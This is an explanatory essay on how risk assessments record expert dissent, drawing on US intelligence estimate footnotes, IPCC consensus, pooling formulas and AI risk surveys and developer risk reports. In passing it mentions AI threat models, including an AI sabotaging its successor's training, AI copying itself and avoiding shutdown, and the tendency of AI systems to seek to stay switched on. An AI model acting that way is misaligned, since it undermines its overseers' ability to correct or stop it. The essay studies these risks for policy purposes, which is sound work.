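# Recording dissent and unresolved expert disagreement in risk assessments

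## What it means to record a disagreement

A risk assessment sets out how likely some harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the danger calls for action. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The ministers, regulators and company boards who read an assessment must make decisions, and most cannot check the evidence for themselves. The specialists who write it often reach different conclusions when the evidence about a rare event is thin. They can then average their views, soften the wording until everyone accepts it, or write down that they disagree and why.

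Three institutions have useful experience with this problem. US intelligence agencies produce National Intelligence Estimates, which give senior officials the agencies' best collective judgment on questions such as whether one country will attack another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published assessments of climate science for governments since 1990. The International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition, summarises for policymakers what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. More than 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produce it with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

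AI developers have more recently begun to publish risk assessments of their own models, and their practices are still developing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its rules for catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy calls the company's arrangements for outside review an experiment.

### Threat models, thresholds and risk reports

A developer's assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, by what steps, and what would stop it. For example, a threat model might describe a science graduate who asks a chatbot for help making a toxin, or an AI system that sabotages the training of its successor inside the company.

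The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes OpenAI's commitment to keep a threat model for each category of severe harm it tracks and to base its thresholds on those models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

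The results reach readers in two main kinds of document. A system card usually comes out with a new model and describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards apply. A risk report covers more ground and comes out on its own schedule, every three to six months at Anthropic. It must assess the overall danger from the company's models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The section starts with a threat model, then presents eight claims (one is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities"), and ends with a list of limitations and an overall judgment. System cards, risk reports and similar papers together make up a developer's threat documentation.

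Under Anthropic's policy, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decide whether it is adequate. The board and a separate oversight trust receive the report along with the internal feedback, at least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. So the same sentence has to inform both an executive deciding whether to release a model and an outsider judging that decision.

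Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Suppose the company runs an uplift study, a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, the internet. The group with the model gets further through a laboratory task. One biologist concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. A colleague replies that the real obstacle for amateurs is laboratory skill, which no chatbot supplies. A third person agrees with everything the first biologist believes about the trial but would not call the help significant. The report has to include a verdict, and the three have not agreed on one.

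### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

Experts disagree when they give different answers to the same question, as when some members of a group of ten put a risk at 1% and others put it at 30%. Each of them may feel quite sure. If all ten answer "10%, but we are unsure", they share an uncertainty but do not disagree. A disagreement that remains after discussion is unresolved, whether or not anyone formally objects. Dissent is the narrower case in which a named person or body states that they refuse to accept a judgment the rest of the group adopts. Much disagreement never becomes dissent because the doubter is junior, thinks the point is too minor to contest, or was never asked. The majority judgment is the conclusion that the document adopts, and a minority view is a competing conclusion held by some of those consulted.

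A confidence level is a rating of how well supported a judgment is, separate from how probable the event is. For example, a group might assign a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a war, but have high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second.

Separating each judge's uncertainty from disagreement between judges takes some care when collecting opinions. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of how groups rate items, asks each judge for a range instead of a single score. The width of the range measures that judge's uncertainty, and comparing the ranges shows where judges disagree. Most rating tools collect single scores and treat the spread between judges as the measure of uncertainty, which conflates the two. Having no view is different from both. Specialists questioned about two flame retardants for *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on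 the Human Health Risks* complained that the form let them choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know".

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the distinction matters to people who use the numbers, in this case American insurance professionals. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for every badly damaged house, and received advice from two risk-modelling firms. The firms either both put the chance of damage at 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, the insurers wanted premiums 25 to 30 percent higher when the firms gave a range or disagreed than when both said 1%.

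The insurers also priced the two kinds of ambiguity differently. For a one-year contract, they asked 8.5 percent more under conflict than under a shared range for floods, and 13.9 percent more for hurricanes. For house fires, the difference was 8.3 percent in the opposite direction. Cabantous and colleagues think that fire may be a special case because insurers have ample data on it and see little ambiguity. They had also predicted that insurers would attribute a shared range to the difficulty of the task and a conflict to an incompetent adviser, and the type of ambiguity did change the causes that insurers inferred. The prices were hypothetical, and the fire result shows that conflict does not always raise the premium. Still, these were professionals responding to the same two endpoints, and their responses depended on whether the advisers agreed.

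### What experts can disagree about

The three biologists in the weapons example are disagreeing about different things. Assessors need to identify the kind of disagreement before recording it, because an entry that suits one kind is useless for another. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) similarly traces disagreements among central bankers to their assumptions about future shocks, their models of how the economy responds, and their ranking of the possible outcomes. It treats a split as information about what committee members consider relevant, "not noise to be averaged away". In risk assessments, experts can also disagree because they understand the same words differently.

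Disputes over facts are the easiest to resolve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers whether AI could automate research. Among other things, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anyone with the survey forms can settle that. The entry for a factual dispute should give each side's evidence and, if the answer is not yet known, the observation or test that would supply it. It helps to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind.

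Two sides can accept all the same data and still disagree about how to model the problem. METR also argued that Anthropic's reasoning missed a path to danger, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can fully automate the work. A more careful survey count would not answer that objection. Similarly, repeating the uplift study would not persuade the biologist who thinks a lack of bench skill stops amateurs. For disagreements like these, the entry has to describe how each side thinks the harm would come about and the estimate that follows, so that a reader can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

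Experts can also disagree because threshold definitions use terms that careful people read differently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several examples, including Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" to an attacker's ability and the AI company Magic's reference to a model that is "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations". Two experts might both believe that a model raises an amateur's chance of success from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, but only one calls the increase significant, because the chance has doubled. The other sees just one extra success in a thousand attempts. They disagree only about what "significant" means. The remedy is to define the term, in numbers if possible, ask all the experts again, and record any disagreement that remains. Anthropic has done some of this for its threshold on automated research, where doubling the rate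 of progress means making two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

The last kind of disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's policy, which counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The reviewers ask how many thousands, but no experiment can settle that, or what chance of such an event is worth accepting for a useful product. In *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, Shrader-Frechette reports that a US National Research Council committee asked in 1994 that risk assessments separate conclusions based on facts from judgments based on values. The entry for such a dispute should therefore name who accepted the risk and on what grounds, and should not present the choice as a finding. Bengio and colleagues note that AI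 has no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### How a disagreement disappears

Combining experts' estimates into a single number hides their disagreement. A pooled estimate, such as the mean or median of several experts' numbers, can easily be a figure that none of them believes if the group is divided between 1% and 30%. Pooling ranges does not necessarily help. In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud examine a way of combining opinions that cannot distinguish experts who agree on a vague estimate from experts who give precise but conflicting ones.

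Vague wording can also hide disagreement, and the people who use it may not notice. Sherman Kent gives the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent sat on the board that oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates. In March 1951, an estimate concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty experts had worked on the draft. A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

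The board members had all agreed to the sentence, but some thought an attack four times as likely as others did. Their failure to communicate with each other shook Kent most, and he wondered whether five months of earlier estimates had the same flaw. The problem extended well beyond one phrase. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey for the same profession that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

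A group can also leave the disputed item out. In 2007 the IPCC's summary for policymakers projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) reports that this range excluded any acceleration in the rapid ice flow already visible in Greenland and West Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it. The West Antarctic sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. Yet the upper end of the range was lower than in the previous assessment, so a reader who looked only at the numbers would have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

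Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute this to the drive for consensus. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a summary of letters to *Science*, records the complaint that their article misleadingly suggested that a premature push for agreement had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC's summary did acknowledge in words that ice sheets might contribute more, but its range did not include that possible extra contribution, and people remember and repeat the range. The article also cites an older case with a worse outcome. Assessments of the ozone layer played down certain chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted and nearly all models lacked, and those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole.

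Groups have reasons to hide disagreement. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2012) studies a panel of scientists that had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and finds that worries about credibility and authority shaped how they weighed the merits of consensus. A panel that shows its disagreements may lose its readers' trust, but if it hides them, readers cannot tell a settled question from one that the panel found awkward.

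### The forms a record can take

A dissent record is the entry in a risk assessment that states a disagreement, its reasons and how the decision dealt with it. Existing documents do some or all of this in several ways:

- An attributed footnote names the person or agency that rejects a judgment and sits on the same page as the judgment.
- A passage in the text describes the division, often without saying who holds which view.
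- A graded scale of agreement attaches a standard label, such as "medium agreement", to each finding.
- An appendix of differing views gives the minority room to argue its case in its own words.
- A separate published review leaves the original as it stands and sets out the objections under the reviewers' own name.

National Intelligence Estimates are known for recording dissent in footnotes, and the IPCC for using a graded scale. The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement in its text. In the conclusion, Bengio and colleagues write that contributors differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate, but they do not say there how many people hold each view.

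AI developers have gone furthest with separate external reviews, in which people outside the company write an assessment of its risk report. Anthropic asks its reviewers to state whether they disagree with any key claim and why. The reasons can matter more than the verdict, and a tally of who accepted the conclusion would leave them out. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that had come in after the models' release. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

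## What a pooled estimate hides from a decision-maker

An official deciding whether to pay for a safeguard usually wants a single probability. If ten experts have each supplied one, someone has to combine them, and the common formulas give very different results when the experts' estimates form separate clusters. The official then receives a number that depends on the choice of formula, and cannot tell from it that the experts were divided.

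### Three ways to combine ten opinions

Call the experts' probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by the number of experts:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle value after sorting the probabilities from lowest to highest. For an odd number of experts, it is the value in position (n + 1) / 2. Ten experts have no single middle value, so their median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth:

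median = (p₅ + p₆) / 2

The third method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. The method takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back into a probability:

L = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))] / n

log-odds mean = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

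On the log-odds scale, a drop from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as a drop from 50% to 9%. The log-odds mean is therefore sensitive to differences between small probabilities that barely change the arithmetic mean.

Suppose that six experts put the chance of some harm at 1% and four put it at 30%. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%. Averaging the log-odds, which are about −4.60 for the first group and −0.85 for the second, gives −3.10, or a probability of about 4.3%. The median is 1%. No expert believes the chance is 12.6% or 4.3%, and the median doesn't show that four experts put it at 30%. A company that has promised to act when the risk reaches 5% would have to act if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the log-odds average or the median.

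The formulas also react differently when one of the six changes their mind:

| Method | Six at 1%, four at 30% | One of the six drops to one in a billion | One of the six moves to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.3% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 15.5% |

One very confident expert can lower the log-odds mean by a factor of almost five. That expert's confidence doesn't affect the median, but the median can rise from 1% to 15.5% if one person moves from the group with low estimates to the group with high ones.

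Researchers who run large surveys sometimes need more than one formula to pool the answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports economists' estimates of the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The mean answers were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, which add up to 100%. The medians were 38.3%, 50.0% and 10.0%, which add up to 98.3%. Because medians for competing scenarios may not add up to 100%, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports means for those questions and medians for most others. This is sensible, but a reader comparing two headline figures from such a survey needs to check that the same formula produced both.

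### What the lost information is worth

Suppose the safeguard costs $4 million and prevents a harm that would cost $100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of harm is above 4%. An official who relies on the mean estimate of 12.6% expects to lose $12.6 million without the safeguard, and so buys it.

Suppose also that a test could show which camp is right, and that the official gives the 1% camp a weight of 0.6 and the 30% camp a weight of 0.4, in line with their numbers. If the test favours the 1% camp, the official skips the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of 1. If it favours the 30% camp, the official buys the safeguard for 4. Before the result is in, the expected cost is:

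0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

The test lowers the expected cost from 4 to 2.2, so it is worth up to 1.8. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information.

If all ten experts had said 12.6%, the mean would have been the same, but there would have been no disagreement for the test to resolve and no reason to buy it. An official who sees only "12.6%" cannot tell whether the experts agreed or were split. They will buy the safeguard either way and, if the experts were split, will miss a chance to save money by testing first.

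Real tests make mistakes, and their value falls quickly as the error rate rises. A test that picks the right camp nine times out of ten is worth about 0.6 here. One that is right eight times out of ten is worth nothing, because the chance of harm would still be about 5% after a reassuring result, and the official would buy the safeguard anyway. The test also has to address the point on which the experts disagree. For the biologists who disagreed about a chatbot's help with weapons, that would mean a trial in which amateurs had to complete the whole laboratory procedure, not a repeat of the uplift study.

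Some disagreements make no difference to the decision. If the two camps had said 10% and 30%, the official would buy the safeguard whoever was right, and resolving the dispute would save nothing. So the official needs to know each camp's estimate and whether the point at which action becomes worthwhile lies between the two.

### The case for averaging

Pooled estimates have often been accurate. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the middle of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight of 1,198. Robert Clemen's 1989 review of about 200 papers on combining forecasts found that combining usually improved accuracy and that a simple average often did as well as more elaborate methods.

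Part of the advantage is a mathematical certainty. A common way to score a probability is to take its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For any group of forecasts:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

The variance is never negative, so the mean always does at least as well as the experts do on average. If the harm in the example does not happen, the mean scores 0.016, while the ten experts average 0.036. An official who must use one number and does not know which experts are better should therefore prefer the mean to an expert picked at random. The mean can still score worse than the best experts, and here the six who said 1% would each score 0.0001.

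Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to find out which experts make better estimates and described it in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The analyst first asks the experts test questions from their own field whose answers only the analyst knows. For each quantity, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten. They score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Those scores set each expert's weight in the pooled estimate, and experts whose ranges miss too often can get a weight of zero. Analysts have used the method for volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and the melting of ice sheets.

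Cooke and colleagues have found in dozens of studies that these weights usually beat equal ones. Clemen objected in 2008 that much of the evidence came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. In later tests that held some questions back, Cooke's weights still mostly did better. The method needs test questions that resemble the real one, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw them from. Its output is also still a pooled estimate. If the four worried experts received three quarters of the weight, the figure in the example would rise from 12.6% to about 22.8%, and the reader would still not learn that there were two camps.

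### When experts hold different models

Averaging works best when experts make independent errors in estimating the same thing, because the errors partly cancel out. David Keith, who studies climate and energy policy, argued in the 1996 essay *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* that analysts should often leave judgments uncombined when experts instead hold different theories of how a harm comes about. One of Keith's reasons is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Six of the ten experts may share a view because they trained in the same department, or because the assessor invited more people from one school of thought.

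This objection applies to the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 above, which came from counting the experts in each camp. An official who has each camp's estimate, and not just the pooled figure, can check how much the weights matter. Buying the safeguard makes sense as long as the 30% camp gets a weight of more than about 0.1, so the official can be quite unsure about the weights and still be confident in the purchase. The value of the test is more sensitive to the weights. It rises from 1.8 to 2.4 if the 30% camp gets a weight of 0.2.

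Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, gives similar advice in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). When experts disagree about the underlying science, Morgan recommends running the analysis separately with each expert's judgment to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the report need not emphasize the disagreement. If it changes, as it does between 1% and 30% in the example, the decision-maker should see the separate results.

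Officials have to choose even when experts disagree, and choosing amounts to weighting each camp's view. An official who sees both camps' results knows that they are setting the weights and can defend them. With a pooled estimate, the assessor has already set the weights by choosing the formula and which experts to include.

An assessor can also report the pooled figure and the spread together. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests similar wording for a survey about when machines could do every task or occupation. The median expert thought this 20% likely by 2048, while the middle half of the experts gave anything from 1% to 60%. That is much more informative than 20% alone, but it does not show whether the experts cluster at the two ends or scatter in between, and it leaves out their reasons.

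### An attempt to settle a dispute about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and score predictions, has tried to resolve a split much like the one in the example. It began with a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range geopolitical questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

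Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

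| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups hardly converged. Six participants in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments. One sceptic started at one in a billion, the figure in the earlier table.

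The 22 final forecasts have an arithmetic mean of about 12% and a median of 2.2%, so the choice of formula matters as much here as in the invented example. Neither number describes expert opinion in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. They found no crux that came close to closing the gap completely, as the perfect test in the example does.

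Individual participants did find questions whose answers could change their views a good deal, but the two groups tended to find different ones. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A test that would reassure one group might not change the other's view, so an assessor recording such a dispute needs to ask each side separately what would change its mind.

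Much of the remaining gap was about timing and what counts as evidence. The groups were fairly close on the chance of extinction or another severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments and noted that the arrival of more intelligent species had often been fatal for others. One participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If that is right, both groups' estimates justify the same response.

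Small shifts in belief are common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group valued learning under what conditions each side's theory held.

Track records have not settled the dispute either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Cooke's method would therefore have provided little basis for weighting one group above the other.

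### Later surveys

The institute has since moved to larger panels. Murphy and colleagues asked hundreds of experts for ranges as well as middle estimates, which let them separate disagreement between experts from each person's own uncertainty. Across the questions that allowed this, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%. The median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. The researchers kept the individual forecasts and written reasons, so once the outcome is known they can check which arguments held up, which they could not do from the median alone.

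Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and examined what they disagreed about. About 80% of the variation in the main forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty. Most of the rest came from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and very little from different views of how fast AI would improve. For economic growth in 2030, these two disagreements accounted for 16.1% and 0.3% of the variation, respectively. Some of this could be an artefact, since two economists might imagine different AI systems when they read the same description of "rapid" progress. If the result holds, though, better forecasts of AI capabilities would do little to bring these economists' forecasts closer together. To separate these sources of disagreement, the researchers had to avoid pooling methods designed for accuracy, which they warn "will collapse disagreement between forecasters".

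A pooled figure can also hide changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, but among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much. Experts and superforecasters now give nearly identical answers about AI's importance, but this does not show that they now agree about catastrophe.

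### Whether the sceptics have heard the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, they averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale, which looks like indifference. But safety researchers clearly disagreed, averaging 1.57, while industry staff averaged 3.57. Field explains the split by two clusters of belief found in the survey, one that treats AI as a tool people can control and another that treats it as an agent they may be unable to control.

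People in the first cluster tended to know less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

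The evidence for this is fairly weak. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated modestly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated. Field also gave respondents short passages about AI safety to read, and their views barely changed. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had read far more and could summarise the opposing case well, yet their estimates stayed near 0.1%.

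Some disagreement may arise because people have never studied the question. An assessor can check for this with little effort before recording the disagreement, by asking each expert to state the other side's argument in terms that side accepts. Experts who cannot do so need a briefing and a second chance to answer. If they can and their estimates still differ, the disagreement belongs in the assessment.

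## How dissent footnotes work in US National Intelligence Estimates

On 20 October 1950, General Walter Bedell Smith, the new Director of Central Intelligence, told the heads of the other US intelligence agencies how they would work together. The agencies would help to write each National Intelligence Estimate, but the findings would be the Director's. *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) explains that, as a result, the agency heads could argue with the Director but could not outvote him, even if they all disagreed with him. The Director could not make them agree, either. An agency head who refused to accept a judgment could give a different one in a footnote.

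From 1952 to 1967, Kent ran the office that produced the estimates. An early draft of the memorandum that Smith read out gave the agencies collective "responsibility" for approving an estimate. The CIA's general counsel pointed out that the responsibility belonged to the Director alone, and the final version called only for the agencies' collective "judgment".

Kent thought the system would have failed without dissent. If the Director had needed everyone's consent, the estimates would have become "meaningless platitudes", and if he had forced a text on the agencies, they would have rebelled. During the Second World War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed no split opinions in their intelligence committee's papers, and the poor quality of those papers helped persuade military and civilian leaders to change the system. A directive of February 1946 required the CIA's predecessor to note any substantial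 dissent in its reports.

### From a request to a footnote

An estimate begins with a request, usually from the White House or a government department. In Kent's time, his office wrote terms of reference setting out the subject, the period and the main questions, whether or not anyone had the facts to answer them. The agencies sent in what they knew. The office's staff wrote a draft, and the Board of National Estimates, a panel of up to about a dozen senior people, revised it.

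Each agency then sent a representative to a series of meetings, where a Board member chaired and the group reviewed the draft paragraph by paragraph. The best representatives brought written changes, with the words they disliked crossed out and the replacements underlined. The most difficult ones complained that a paragraph made them uncomfortable but could not explain why and would not dissent.

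The chair could settle a small objection by changing a few words. When the disagreement was serious, the chair had a duty to identify it, isolate it and make the objector state it as a dissent. This was hard because representatives saw a footnote as a defeat and preferred softer wording. Such wording could satisfy all of them and still mislead the reader, as "serious possibility" did in 1951.

The chair could not let a majority of agencies decide the text. In the early years, three agencies would sometimes agree on a view and demand that it replace the Board's view, which would move to a footnote. The Board always refused, because the estimate belonged to the Director. The main text therefore did not necessarily reflect what most agencies believed. Smith once told the agency heads that he would be willing to publish an estimate from which every one of them dissented, though he did not want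 to.

Robert Carlin headed the Northeast Asia division of the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1989 to 2002. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005), he writes that an agency that cannot accept a judgment "takes" a footnote, usually after a long argument, and other agencies may then "join" it. In his invented example, an estimate states that a country called Posiland has developed long-range missiles and is about to deploy them. In small type at the bottom of the page, the head of a named agency replies that there is no evidence that Posiland has the means or the intention to do so.

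In Kent's time, the agency heads made the final decision on whether to dissent at a weekly meeting chaired by the Director. They could dissent, join someone else's dissent or try one last time to change the Director's mind. The Director had already received a memorandum listing the disagreements that the representatives had failed to resolve, so surprises were rare. One came in April 1962, when Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, demanded the withdrawal of an estimate on Laos and threatened to get an order from the President. The acting chair refused, but told Hilsman he could dissent from the whole paper. Hilsman did so in almost 1,000 words, and a notice of the dissent appeared on the estimate's cover.

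An average estimate took six to eight weeks, but those on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of 1956, one officer drafted an estimate in about 30 minutes and the agency heads agreed on a text by midnight. Kent thought that rushed papers were often worse, partly because nobody had time to turn conflicting views into clear dissents.

### Who words the dissent

A 1953 directive that Kent quotes allowed any agency to "dissent to any feature of an estimate" and required the footnote to identify the dissenter and state their position. Dissenters chose their own wording. A 1947 directive had asked for an "agreed" statement of dissent, which would have given the other side some control, but later versions dropped "agreed". One Director said dissenters could put in the Lord's Prayer if they wanted to. Kent somewhat regretted this freedom because he thought a dissent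 should define the disagreement as precisely as possible, for the benefit of both sides.

Dissent footnotes had a few customary limits. One dissenter wanted a footnote of several hundred words printed in full beside the conclusions at the front, where busy readers would see it. The chair objected that it might be as long as the conclusions themselves, so the dissenter put a short version there and referred readers to the full one. Dissenters were also not supposed to point out that they had been right before, or to insult the text's supporters. Allen Dulles, who succeeded Smith as Director, told one dissenter that an insulting footnote would force him to add a footnote to the footnote, and so on without end.

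For years, footnotes gave only the dissenter's title. In 1965, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara saw several dissents from the military services in an estimate and asked, "Who is this nameless dissenter?" From that November, estimates printed the names of those who agreed and those who dissented. A named official has to defend the view later, and readers know whom to ask.

The Director could not dissent, because the estimate was his own. This caused a problem in February 1956, when every other agency head thought that sending American arms to Israel would provoke strong and united Arab opposition. Dulles, the Director, thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences if the shipment was moderate and mostly defensive. He gave the majority view one paragraph of the main text and his own view the next, although he could have kept only his own in the text and put the others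 in a footnote. The United States did not send the arms at that point, so neither prediction was tested.

The footnote also discouraged officials from taking their objections to the President in private. At a briefing on Soviet forces, an Air Force general interrupted to tell President Eisenhower he disagreed with one of the findings. Eisenhower asked whether the estimate had a footnote about it. It did not, and Dulles had never heard the objection, so Eisenhower sent the paper back. The other agencies considered the general's view, but none accepted it, and it went into a footnote. The President could then read the general's view knowing that specialists from several agencies had examined it and disagreed with it.

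### The rules today

The CIA closed Kent's old office in 1973, and the National Intelligence Council now produces the estimates. The council reports to the Director of National Intelligence, a post that Congress created in 2004 to oversee all the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes a process much like the one Kent knew, with terms of reference, a draft, coordination among the agencies and approval by their heads. The conclusions still represent the Director's official position.

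The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires the Council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". An older version, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, required this only "whenever the Council considers appropriate". That phrase has been removed, but the Council still has considerable discretion because the section does not define an alternative view, give the dissenting agency control of the wording, or set a minimum length or a place on the page. The Director can also dismiss the Council's members, who make these choices, at will.

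Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), sets standards for all analysis by the agencies. Under it, analysts should fully consider significant differences in judgment, such as one between two agencies, and bring them to readers' attention. The directive does not define "significant". Later amendments strengthened the position of an ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, and required annual training in the standards.

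The directive also calls for analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and identify developments that would make each one more or less likely. This is useful, but it does not record dissent. A team can fairly describe a possibility that none of its members believes, and the reader still will not know whether another agency believes it.

Analysts must also keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, which makes it easier to see which of the two the agencies disagree about.

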